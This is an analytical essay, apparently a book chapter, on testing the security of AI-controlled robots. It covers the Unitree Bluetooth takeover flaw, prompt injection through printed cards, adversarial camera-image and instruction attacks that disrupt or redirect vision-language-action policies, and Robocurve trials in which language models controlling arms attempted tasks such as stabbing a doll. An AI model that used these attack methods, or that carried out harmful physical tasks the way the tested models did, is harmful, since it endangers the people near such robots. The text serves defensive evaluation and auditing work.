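An attacker who controls the robot's computer doesn't need to influence the policy. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that allowed this kind of control over robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1 as affected. Owners set up the robots' Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and the set-up service did not properly check who was sending it commands. Anyone within range could run programs with full administrator rights, without knowing anything about the policy or appearing in front of a camera.

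According to the researchers, an infected robot could also search for other Unitree robots within range and take them over. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the four-legged and humanoid robots share firmware, the built-in software that operates them. This helps explain why one flaw affected both. The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but the same access would have allowed much more.

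*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the formal disclosure by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and that the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon distribute them. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address this flaw.

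Researchers disclosed two more flaws in August 2026, this time in the G1 EDU. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that one of them lets an attacker use Bluetooth to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's walking. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, states that the attacker needs neither pairing nor a password. When the researchers published their findings on 27 August, nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected firmware version.

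Anthropic's trials of language models on a Go2 would have given the same results whether or not a stranger could take over the robot by Bluetooth. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use only isolated Wi-Fi networks, and neither step involves the policy.

### Where the metaphor fails

Suppose the workbench arm had a faultless policy that put the scissors in the tray whatever anyone placed on the bench. Someone who controlled the arm's computer could still stop the policy's program and send their own target angles to the joint controllers. They could also replace the weights or feed the policy old camera images, so taking over the computer makes the other two kinds of attack possible. The policy's quality makes no difference here, although the metaphor suggests that a sound brain means a sound robot.

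A bad policy, on the other hand, may do little harm if the rest of the robot limits it. The energy of a moving arm is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

where $m$ is the moving mass and $v$ its speed. If 4 kilograms of arm and scissors move at 1.5 metres per second, they carry 4.5 joules. At a limit of 0.25 metres per second, they carry 0.125 joules, or 36 times less. The limit also makes the emergency stop more useful. If the owner needs a second to reach the button, the gripper travels 25 centimetres in that time instead of a metre and a half.

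These limits hold during a takeover only if the intruder can't change them. Someone with administrator rights can change a speed limit stored as a setting on the robot's main computer. If a separate safety controller enforces the limit and can cut the motors' power, the intruder has to defeat that controller as well.

### Is security a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general argument of this kind in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, a language model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud by the request alone, because the harmful part may be a link that someone adds later. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model.

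Their essay's argument applies well to robots, though the essay isn't about them. A command to move the gripper 30 centimetres to the left is harmless over an empty bench but may injure someone whose hand is there. The policy may be unable to detect the hand, since the forearm can hide it from the overhead camera. On this view, calling a policy secure makes little sense, because the same policy can be dangerous on one robot and fairly harmless on another.

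In practice, this calls for protective layers that work independently of the AI. A familiar example is the emergency stop, which the international standard ISO 10218 requires on industrial robots. It stops the arm whatever the policy returns. Simple layers are also fast. A fixed speed limit, for example, needs almost no computation. Li and colleagues warn that a safeguard that takes too long to compute can make even a correct decision useless.

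But choosing the limits requires knowing what the policy does. A force of 50 newtons spread over a square centimetre of flat gripper gives a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. On a scissor tip with an area of a tenth of a square millimetre, the same force gives 500. Whether a 50-newton limit protects anyone therefore depends on whether the policy carries scissors with the points facing outwards, and the owner has to watch it carry scissors to find out.

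The printed-note study shows the same dependence. Samarakoon and colleagues added a warning to the model's instructions, telling it to ignore any text in the scene. This reduced the attacks' success from 29.4% to 0.3% with Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% with GPT-4o. When the command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. An engineer who tested the warning only on Gemini would overestimate how well it works on GPT-4o.

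Gao and colleagues found something similar when they protected parts of a network's memory against flips. Protecting only the layer of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs actions achieved nothing, because three flips elsewhere did the same damage. When they also protected one early layer, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, the attack needed 100 flips. On π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates actions didn't help. The team used gradients to locate the weak points, so an owner with only black-box access could not have designed this protection.

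Some layers of protection need no such knowledge. The emergency stop is one, and another is a program that covers all text in the image before the model receives it. Samarakoon and colleagues tested this program, and no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials, but a robot that has to read medicine labels couldn't use it. Error-correcting memory can protect every weight whatever the policy does. Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, plus the time for checking. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore strongest for selective protections, which use fewer resources or leave the robot more useful, but work only if their designer has found the right weak points.

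### What each kind of test can support

For attacks through the cameras, the two positions fit together in one formula:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{bad command}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{bad command})$$

A policy test estimates the first factor for a given attack. The second depends on the protective layers, and the owner has to measure it on the commands that this attack produces. Suppose a card on the bench makes the policy return a dangerous command in 30% of rollouts. In ordinary use, a checking program has stopped 95% of the policy's dangerous commands, most of which would have driven the arm into the bench. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.05 suggests harm in 1.5% of rollouts. But if the dangerous command caused by the card is always to open the gripper over the edge of the bench, and the program checks only for collisions, it stops none of these commands and harm occurs in 30% of rollouts.

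A policy test can thus support a claim about how often, across rollouts, cards of a certain kind changed where the arm put the scissors, compared with a blank card, given specific weights, wrapper and settings. It can also show that one policy resists such cards better than another, or that a written warning helps a particular planner. All of these claims assume that the attacker works only through the policy's observations and that the robot still runs the policy the owner tested.

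To claim that nobody in the hallway can take over the arm, the owner must test its computer and radio links. To claim that the running weights are the ones she tested, she must check the memory as well as the file. She can test the speed limit without a policy by having a short program send extreme target angles to the controllers. Testing whether an attack could injure someone requires the whole robot, with the real gripper, the real scissors and a dummy hand on the bench.

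Testing the whole robot doesn't replace testing the policy, because it may not show which part prevented the harm. If the arm passes only because the speed limit made a bad movement harmless, the result no longer holds once somebody raises the limit.

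## What counts as a policy's behaviour

Before the owner of the workbench arm can count failures, she has to decide whether to judge a rollout by its commands, its path, its result or any injury it causes. Suppose the policy sets the elbow two degrees too high in response to one image. The gripper swings wide, the points of the scissors pass three centimetres from the dummy hand on the bench, and the scissors then land in the tray. The command was slightly wrong and the path was dangerous, but the task succeeded and there was no injury.

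### Four levels

A tester can examine behaviour at the level of a single action, the command $a_t$ that the policy returns for one observation. She compares it with a reference, usually what a skilled person did at that moment, and records the difference. She can do this with recorded images because the robot doesn't have to move.

The trajectory is the full record of a rollout, including the states $s_t$ of the bench and the arm:

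$$\xi = (s_1, o_1, a_1, s_2, o_2, a_2, \dots, s_T)$$

The tester can use the trajectory to calculate the gripper's speed, the force of its grip and how close the scissors' blades came to anything. The task outcome is whether the rollout ended as the task required, for example with the scissors in the tray. Harm is the injury or damage that the rollout caused. It depends on the trajectory and on facts that no camera may show, such as whether the blades were sharp.

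A complete trajectory determines the outcome, but a tester can infer little about the trajectory from the outcome alone. The outcome also doesn't establish whether the robot caused harm. An arm that never moves fails every task without cutting anyone, while an arm that puts the scissors in the tray every time may cut somebody on the way.

### How small errors grow

Scores for single actions are the easiest to collect, but they are a poor guide to how a policy behaves over a whole run, because a policy that strays from the expert's path tends to stray further.

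Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for a policy trained by imitation. Suppose the policy makes a mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations that occur in the expert's own runs. Suppose also that every step at which things are going wrong costs one unit. Over $T$ steps, the policy's expected cost $J(\pi)$ and the expert's cost $J(\pi^{*})$ then satisfy

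$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

For a 200-step rollout with an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most $200^2 \times 0.001 = 40$ steps. A program that labels 200 separate photographs with the same error rate makes 0.2 mistakes on average.

The difference comes from assuming that the policy never recovers. An error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps gives roughly a 20% chance of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first step, so one rollout in five is wrong for all 200 steps, and the average is $0.2 \times 200 = 40$ wrong steps per rollout. If the risk is the same at every step, mistakes begin halfway through on average, and the average falls to about 20 wrong steps.

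Real policies often do better than this ceiling because they recover from some of their mistakes. In the later work that introduced DAgger, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon measured the error rate on observations from the policy's own runs instead of the expert's. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could correct it with the loss of at most $u$ steps, the policy loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ extra steps. With $u = 10$, that is 2 steps instead of 40. So an error rate of 0.001 could be excellent or dreadful, depending on when the mistakes happen and whether the arm can recover from them.

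The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants the arm to do something in particular. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied small changes to an instruction that make a VLA carry out a different task. They imagine a reference controller that would reach the attacker's goal, and write $\epsilon_k$ for the gap between its actions and the attacked policy's actions at the $k$-th computation. After $K$ computations, the distance $\delta_K$ between where the two would leave the robot and its surroundings is at most

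$$L_u\left(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \alpha^2\,\epsilon_{K-3} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\right)$$

Here $L_u$ limits how far a difference in action can shift the next state, and $\alpha$ limits how much an existing difference grows between one computation and the next. Suppose the arm executes 200 commands, five per computation, so $K = 40$. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, a gap at the first computation counts about 41 times as much as an equal gap at the last. If $\alpha$ is below 1, an early gap counts less than an equal gap later on.

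These gaps have to come from the states that the attacked policy itself reaches. If an attacker tests an altered instruction on images recorded during ordinary runs, the robot may never see those images when following that instruction, because it sends the robot somewhere else.

### Errors at the decisive moments

Single-action scores have a second weakness, unrelated to error growth. The exact action matters little during most of a rollout. If the arm carries the scissors through open air five centimetres higher than the demonstrator did, the outcome is the same, but a difference of five millimetres at the grasp can decide whether the gripper closes on the handle. The carrying takes up far more of the recording than the grasp.

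Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, measured how much this distorts comparisons between policies. They ran 27 versions of VLAs, which differed in features such as architecture, amount of training data and length of training, on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks. They then tried to predict the ranking by success rate from recordings alone, using two scores. The ordinary score was the median squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's over whole demonstrations. The alternative counted only critical intervals, such as grasping, inserting and fine alignment, which a vision-language model picked out from the videos.

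The team compared the rankings using rank correlation. A value of −1 means lower error always goes with a higher success rate, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was −0.61 for the ordinary score and −0.87 for the critical-interval score.

The ordinary score did worst on five versions of one model trained on between 20% and 100% of the available data. Its correlation there was +0.90, so it ranked the five almost in reverse order. Choosing the version with the lowest error would have meant a success rate about 9 percentage points below that of the best version. The critical-interval score had a correlation of −0.70, so its ranking was imperfect, but it identified the best version. Both scores correctly ranked five versions that differed only in length of training.

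In a group of five versions, swapping two places in the ranking can change the correlation a good deal, so the result for all 27 is more reliable. Some of the improvement may also have come from the way the new score smooths overlapping action chunks, as the robot's own software would, and allows for small differences in timing. The score still relies on images from expert demonstrations, which don't show what a policy does after it has strayed, and Huang and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for rollouts. On tasks missing from the training data, the new score's correlation weakened to −0.69, although the ordinary score's weakened much further, to −0.36.

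An attacker can choose when to disturb the robot. If a disturbance shifts the gripper by a centimetre only while it closes, the median error over the rollout barely changes, but the arm may miss the scissors every time.

### Disruption, steering and broken limits

A definition of security failure therefore has to cover the whole trajectory. It is a rule $F$ that takes a complete rollout and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester should write the rule down before the test, because an arm under attack behaves oddly in many ways and the tester may be tempted to count whichever looks worst as the failure.

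Such rules come in three main kinds. Under a disruption rule, the attack succeeds if the task fails. Under a steering rule, it succeeds if the robot does what the attacker chose. Under a safety-limit rule, it succeeds if the robot crosses some limit at any moment, whatever happens afterwards:

$$F_{\text{disrupt}} = \mathbf{1}[s_T \notin Y_{\text{task}}], \qquad F_{\text{steer}} = \mathbf{1}[s_T \in Y_{\text{attacker}}], \qquad F_{\text{limit}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\max_t c(s_t, a_t) > c_{\max}\big]$$

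The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. $Y_{\text{task}}$ is the set of final states in which the scissors are in the tray, and $Y_{\text{attacker}}$ might be the set in which they are on the floor. The function $c$ measures something dangerous, such as the gripper's speed, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest value the tester will accept. An attacker may aim at a movement instead of a final state, in which case the steering rule has to refer to that movement.

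If a printed card makes the arm freeze, only the disruption rule returns 1. If the arm moves the blades past the dummy hand too fast and then places them neatly in the tray, only the safety-limit rule returns 1. A tester who checked only the tray would record that second run as a success.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, show how much disrupting a policy can differ from steering it. They used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot on artificial tissue. In one task the robot lifted foam, representing dead tissue, into a container, and in the other it pushed a needle into an artificial wound. Three kinds of policy controlled it: ACT, a diffusion policy and π0. The attacker had white-box access and could alter the camera images before they reached the policy, but not the joint readings or the controller.

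To disrupt the robot, the team calculated changes to the image that pushed the action as far as possible from the normal one. To steer it, they set a target action by adding a chosen offset to each joint's normal command, then calculated image changes that brought the action as close as possible to that target. They ran ten trials for each combination of policy, task and attack.

Without an attack, the three policies moved the foam in nine, nine and seven of ten trials. With random noise added to the images, they succeeded in nine, eight and six. The two strongest disruptive methods reduced all three to zero. One of these changed the images about as little as the noise did, so its particular pattern must have caused the failures. The other changed them more visibly, so the noise is a weaker comparison for it.

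The policies that scored zero moved in different ways. ACT and π0 tended to lurch, and the gripper shot far past its target. The diffusion policy moved smoothly while its errors built up, and it could end with a bad grasp. A disruption rule treats these failures alike, although a lurching needle could do a patient much more damage than a bad grasp on dead tissue.

For the steering attacks, Jin and colleagues also measured how far the targeted joint moved in the attacker's chosen direction, as a percentage of its normal movement. One method, which recalculated the change for every image, prevented the diffusion policy and π0 from ever succeeding at the foam task. But it failed to steer either policy, because the targeted joint moved against the chosen direction, by 1.1% for the diffusion policy and 0.6% for π0.

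Another method, which imitates changes in lighting, did move the joint in the intended direction, by 1.9% to 4.6% in the foam task and by 0.2% to 0.7% in suturing. It is hard to say how useful shifts of this size are to an attacker. The paper warns that steering can turn small actions into large, dangerous ones, but a single percentage could result equally from one violent jerk or from a nudge that doesn't change where the needle goes.

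Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a stricter rule. In their running example, the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove" and the attacker wants the bowl on the plate. The attacker may, for example, misspell "stove" as "staove", but the altered text must still read as the original command and must not mention the plate. The attack counts only if the bowl ends up on the plate and not on the stove. Under this rule, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine VLAs they tested.

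This is much stronger evidence of control than a high rate of task failure, because a bowl can miss the stove in many ways and few of them leave it on the plate. The attacker had considerable help, though. The threat model allowed trial rollouts in the task's own environment, and the team first checked that the policy could do the attacker's task when asked openly. The result is therefore about redirecting a policy to a task it can already do. The rule checks only the final state, so it doesn't record whether the robot hit anything on the way.

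### What an attack success rate compares

Suppose the owner tests a printed card in 100 scenes, running each scene once with a blank card and once with the printed one. The arm puts the scissors in the tray in 80 scenes with the blank card and in 30 with the printed card. Matching up the scenes gives this table:

| | Succeeds with printed card | Fails with printed card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
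| Succeeds with blank card | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Fails with blank card | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

She could truthfully report a failure rate of 70% under attack. She could also report that the card raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%, or that it made the arm fail in 52 of the 80 scenes (65%) where it had succeeded without the card. The visitor who left the card wanted the scissors on the floor, and they may have ended up there in only 9 scenes.

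People could reasonably call any of these the attack success rate. The 70% is the least informative because it includes 18 scenes in which the arm also failed without the attack. By that measure, any attack on a policy that never managed the task would score 100%, even if the attacker left a blank card. The 50-point rise excludes the ordinary failures, but it subtracts the two scenes the arm gained from the 52 it lost.

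The 65% measures how often the card stops an arm that would otherwise have worked. But one success with a blank card doesn't prove that the arm always succeeds in that scene. If every scene had an 80% chance of success, the arm would fail by chance in about 16 of the 80 successful scenes when tried again with a blank card. The owner can check this by running the blank-card trials twice.

The visitor's own goal needs a baseline too. If the scissors fall on the floor in 9 scenes out of 100 with the printed card and in 4 out of 100 with a blank card, the printed card accounts for only about 5 of the 9. The baseline matters more when policies often reach the goal without an attack. Some VLAs largely ignore their instructions, and one that tends to put bowls on plates would appear to obey an attacker who wanted a bowl on a plate.

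Published figures can be ambiguous in the same way. Jin and colleagues report that their attacks reduced success by 61% on average. In their results, average success fell from about 72% to 11%, so the 61% is a drop in percentage points. The attacks eliminated about 84% of the original successes.

A policy can also look safer than it is when a test has no baseline. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) gave VLAs instructions that paired an ordinary act with a harmful reason for doing it. One model, OFT, failed every one of these requests, but it also failed every request that came with a harmless reason, because it could not handle the extra sentence. Without that comparison, its failures could have been mistaken for caution. None of the VLAs in the study could have refused, since they output only actions.

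### When the camera images are false

A general language model that controls a robot through tool calls can refuse a dangerous task, so a tester can check whether it tried the task as well as whether it succeeded. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation founded in 2026, runs such tests on real robot arms. Its founders argue in *Robocurve*, a profile on the website of their investor Y Combinator, that laboratories mostly evaluate robots in-house and that nobody really knows how good anyone else's are.

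In September 2026 the company published 300 trials of five tasks that a safe robot should refuse, among them stabbing a baby doll and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task in all 20 trials but never refused any of the others, while GPT-6 Astra never refused the doll task. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Fable 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a VLA, only 6 of 71. MolmoAct2 completed so few mainly because it was the least able to carry them out, so ranking the models by completed harms would make it look by far the safest. An overheating arm cut short 25 of the 300 trials. The company kept these in its figures and scored 22 of them as failed attempts, but leaving them out changes the completion rates only slightly.

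A model's answers in conversation are no substitute for such trials. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models on the five tasks by having them give written instructions or a plan, write Python code, or command the grippers directly in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. Refusals in text did not carry over to control of the robot.

Robocurve's next experiment makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. In November 2026 the company announced RoboSpoof, with a report titled *You Can't See Everything*. According to Arab 48, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The researchers tested them on five dangerous tasks, again including ones with the doll, a toaster and hazardous chemicals. In each trial the model received the original images, images blurred to imitate an unclear lens, or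 images edited to hide the danger. The edited images showed an apple instead of the doll, a pot instead of the toaster, and ordinary drink labels on the chemicals. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and image type 12 times, for a total of 900 trials.

*人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), from the Japanese outlet ASCII, reports that the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials with original images, 263 of 300 with blurred images and 291 of 300 with edited ones. Blurring thus raised the attempt rate by 61 percentage points and editing by 70. The researchers supplied the dangerous instructions, so the models failed to refuse the task but did not initiate it. The counts cover only attempts, and the September trials show how far attempts and completed harms can differ.

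In the doll task, the instruction was to stab the object on the table. If a model identifies that object as an apple, stabbing it is quite ordinary, so it is unclear whether the model has failed.

One answer is that it has not. If an edited image exactly matched a picture of a real apple, the policy would have to treat the two alike. Requiring it to spare the doll would then mean requiring it never to cut an apple. On this view, the 291 attempts show a weakness in the cameras or in the link that carries their images, and a better policy would not fix that weakness.

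The other answer is that the policy has failed, because the knife went towards the doll. The threat model let the attacker alter the images, and the policy was the last part of the system that could have stopped the movement. The images may also have contained signs of editing. An editing program could draw the apple slightly differently for each of three cameras, or let it flicker as the arm moved. If a policy could have detected such signs and didn't, it is too generous to call its action reasonable.

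For edited images the first answer seems better as a judgement of the policy and the second as a judgement of the robot. Blurred images are different, because a blurred image shows the policy that it cannot see properly. Let $p$ be the chance that the object is something the arm must not stab, $H$ the cost of stabbing it and $B$ the benefit of doing the task. Stopping is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

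If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the arm should stop once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. A vague shape under a knife leaves more doubt than that, but a sharp picture of an apple may not. The 263 attempts on blurred images, though fewer, therefore count more heavily against these models than the 291 on edited ones.

A tester could check this reading with a real apple. If a model stabs a blurred apple as readily as a blurred doll, its uncertainty isn't affecting what it does. If it refuses to stab either, it has become cautious, and the owner has to decide whether she can use an arm that stops whenever a lens is dirty.

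The two kinds of image also require attackers with different access. To make a doll look like an apple, an attacker has to alter the images between the cameras and the policy. Robocurve produced its blur by altering the images, but a visitor to the workbench might get much the same effect by smearing the overhead camera's lens.

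## Why behaviour rather than internals is measured

A failure criterion such as "the scissors end up on the floor" refers only to what the arm does. If the owner of the workbench arm had its weights, she could instead record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from images to actions, and look for signs of trouble there. Most security tests don't examine activations, and the usual argument for this has four premises. A policy can injure someone only through its actions. Networks with different internals can behave identically. Outside testers often can't see the internals. And anyone can compare what two robots do, but there is no settled way to compare the internals of policies built differently.

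### Harm comes through actions

A robot holding scissors can cut someone only after its policy returns an action and the joint controllers carry it out, so an activation inside the policy does no harm by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that an analysis of an attack must follow its effect to the final state of the robot's surroundings.

The premise holds only if "action" includes commands that come late or not at all. If the policy's program freezes while the blades rest against someone's hand, the joint controllers keep pushing towards the last target and injure the person because no new command arrives to stop them.

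One objection to measuring behaviour is that it may reveal a mistake too late to prevent harm. As Li and colleagues point out, a content filter can't correct a robot's mistake after the fact. In a test, a dummy hand takes the damage, so the tester can wait to see what the arm does. In ordinary use, the owner would rather know before the blades move, and the network's activations occur slightly before the action. Someone who accepts that all harm comes through actions can therefore still want a warning from inside the network.

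### Different networks can behave identically

Imagine a network that receives one number $x$, the gripper's distance from the scissors in centimetres, and returns one number $y$, the elbow's target angle in degrees. Between them sit two hidden units. Each computes a weighted sum and returns zero if the sum is negative, an operation that engineers write as ReLU:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x), \qquad y = 3h_1 + 4h_2$$

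Now swap the two units. Multiply everything going into the old second unit by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. Halve everything going into the old first unit and double its outgoing weight. The result is a network with different numbers throughout:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(12 - 4x), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = g_1 + 6g_2$$

At $x = 2$ the hidden values are 3 and 1 in the original network and 4 and 1.5 in the altered one, but both networks return 13 degrees. They agree for every other $x$ too, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so dividing a unit's outgoing weight by $c$ cancels the effect of multiplying its ReLU input by $c$. A layer of 256 such units can be ordered in about $10^{507}$ ways, and each unit can be rescaled in infinitely many ways, without changing the network's output.

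Both networks would move the arm identically, so any test of the arm's movements correctly gives them the same result. A rule about internals might give them different results. For example, "Stop if the first hidden unit exceeds 3.5" would halt the altered network at $x = 2$ but not the original.

An analyst could remove these differences by matching up the units before comparing the networks, but networks trained separately differ in more than order and scale. A stronger argument for examining internals is that a tester never knows that two real policies agree on every input. They may match in 500 rollouts and differ in the next, and the difference may have been visible in their weights all along. So the example shows that we can say what a safe policy would do without examining internals, but not that internals are useless for finding out whether a particular policy is safe.

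### What outside testers can see

The access robot developers gave in 2025 and 2026 ranged from full weights to nothing. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) could study the internals of OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA 2.0 because all three are public. Physical Intelligence's hosted service returns only actions, and most outsiders can't test Google DeepMind's on-robot VLA at all.

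A test that needs only inputs and outputs works on more policies than one that needs activations, and it may be the only kind that works on the newest policies. For example, Physical Intelligence's open model dates from April 2025, while the company offers its latest model through a hosted service.

But developers choose to limit access, and they could choose otherwise. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several ways to let auditors examine a model's internals without the model leaking. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and run the analyses auditors request. It could also let auditors work on its premises, as nuclear sites do with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Contracts could bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also note that companies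 have lobbied on this question. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum that any informative audit needs. It lists several advantages: the same audit works on any kind of model, it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. For robots, the last advantage holds only if the owner runs the whole arm in a closed loop, with its own wrapper. If she just sends recorded photographs to a hosted policy, she learns which actions it returns for them, but not where the scissors would end up.

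### Comparing policies built in different ways

The owner may be choosing among ACT (80 million weights), π0.5 (3 billion) and OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion). They produce actions by different methods, but she can test each on the same bench and count how often the scissors reach the tray. If the wrappers are correct, the three counts measure the same thing.

Their activations have no such common unit. A single number inside a network usually mixes several things, such as the gripper's height and the colour of the tray. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ from a large dictionary:

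$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and penalises using many directions at once, so most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature, and hope that it corresponds to something a person can name. (Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.)

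Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. To check whether the features kept the information a policy needs, they put the autoencoder's reconstruction of the policy's activations back into the running policy and measured its success. An autoencoder can process the activation for each planned action separately or average the activations first. Switching from separate processing to averaging reduced success from 81% to 3% on π0.5 and from 80% to 7% on OpenVLA-OFT, barely changed it on SmolVLA, and raised it from 51% to 80% on X-VLA. Inserting the reconstruction in another way removed the collapse on OpenVLA-OFT. A researcher who used one recipe for all five would therefore have confused differences between the policies with differences in how well the recipe suited them.

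This may be a temporary problem. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares VLAs with world-action models, which also predict what the cameras will show next. It attributes the difficulty of comparing their features to mismatched architectures and to activations that mix meanings. It therefore trains autoencoders on corresponding kinds of activation in each model, such as those for current images and those for actions. It then classifies features by how they fire, for example in how many rollouts and for how long, instead of by their position in the network. If such methods become reliable, the fourth premise will no longer hold.

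### What a test may never reach

The main argument against relying on behaviour is that a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, and an attacker may pick a different one. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, and that testers have to guess which inputs are worth trying. Testers can easily miss failures that need an unusual input, such as a backdoor's trigger.

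They have other complaints about black-box tests. A tester can't examine a system's parts separately, so she may not know whether a filter or the model behind it blocked a bad request. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does reveal a failure, it gives the developer little help in repairing it beyond training on the examples that failed.

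With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for bad inputs, disturb the activations directly, and retrain the model a little to see whether an unwanted ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This might be the most useful kind of access for the workbench arm, because if no demonstration shows a hand near the scissors, the owner knows to test that case first.

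They also give an example of how internals might support a claim that something won't happen. An auditor worries that a language model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access she can only try examples, but with white-box access she can also train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics.

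A similar test for the arm would check whether a classifier can detect from the arm's activations that a printed card is on the bench. If it can't, the card probably can't influence the arm's behaviour, although the classifier may just be too simple to detect it. The tester learns very little from a successful classifier, because a policy can register something and not act on it. Grant and colleagues found this with instructions. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each VLA with over 99% accuracy, yet four of the five VLAs gave the instruction less weight than the images whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally.

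Casper and colleagues wrote mostly about language and image models. How far their argument applies to robots depends on what researchers have found inside robot policies.

### Features that people can name

Ahmed and colleagues looked for features that matched facts such as "the gripper is about to close" or "the robot is holding the bowl". They named each feature using one set of rollouts and kept the name only if, on other rollouts, the fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired. On OpenVLA, the names also had to hold for new starting positions and for a task the researchers had set aside. Many features passed, but individual neurons and features from an untrained copy of the network did not.

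We can learn nothing about an attacker's scene from a feature that fires only in familiar ones. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study, by Aiden Swann and others, found most features in VLAs to be this narrow. At most one in ten was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred. Ahmed and colleagues think the earlier study got this result because it averaged all the activations for an image into one vector. The names they gave to features in their own study still fit in new scenes, but those scenes were ordinary, and they had only five attempts per task to check the names on the real robot.

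To see whether the policies used these features, the team held one at a high value while the simulated robot ran. On OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 features that stood for movements, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features at the same strength had little effect. On π0.5, however, raising a feature that predicted movement along one axis cut the share of steps in the predicted direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when the team raised random features. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a wrong name for the feature. An owner who saw that feature rise would still have needed rollouts to learn which way it would move the robot's arm.

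Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the computation. They recorded the activations of a policy's action-generating layers during one task, then inserted them at every step while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. Excluding the few steps where both tasks called for much the same movement, π0.5 moved as it had in the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 rollouts. For GR00T N1.5, the figure was 57.0% when the researchers compared commands and 6.7% when they compared gripper velocity, so the result depends heavily on how behaviour is measured.

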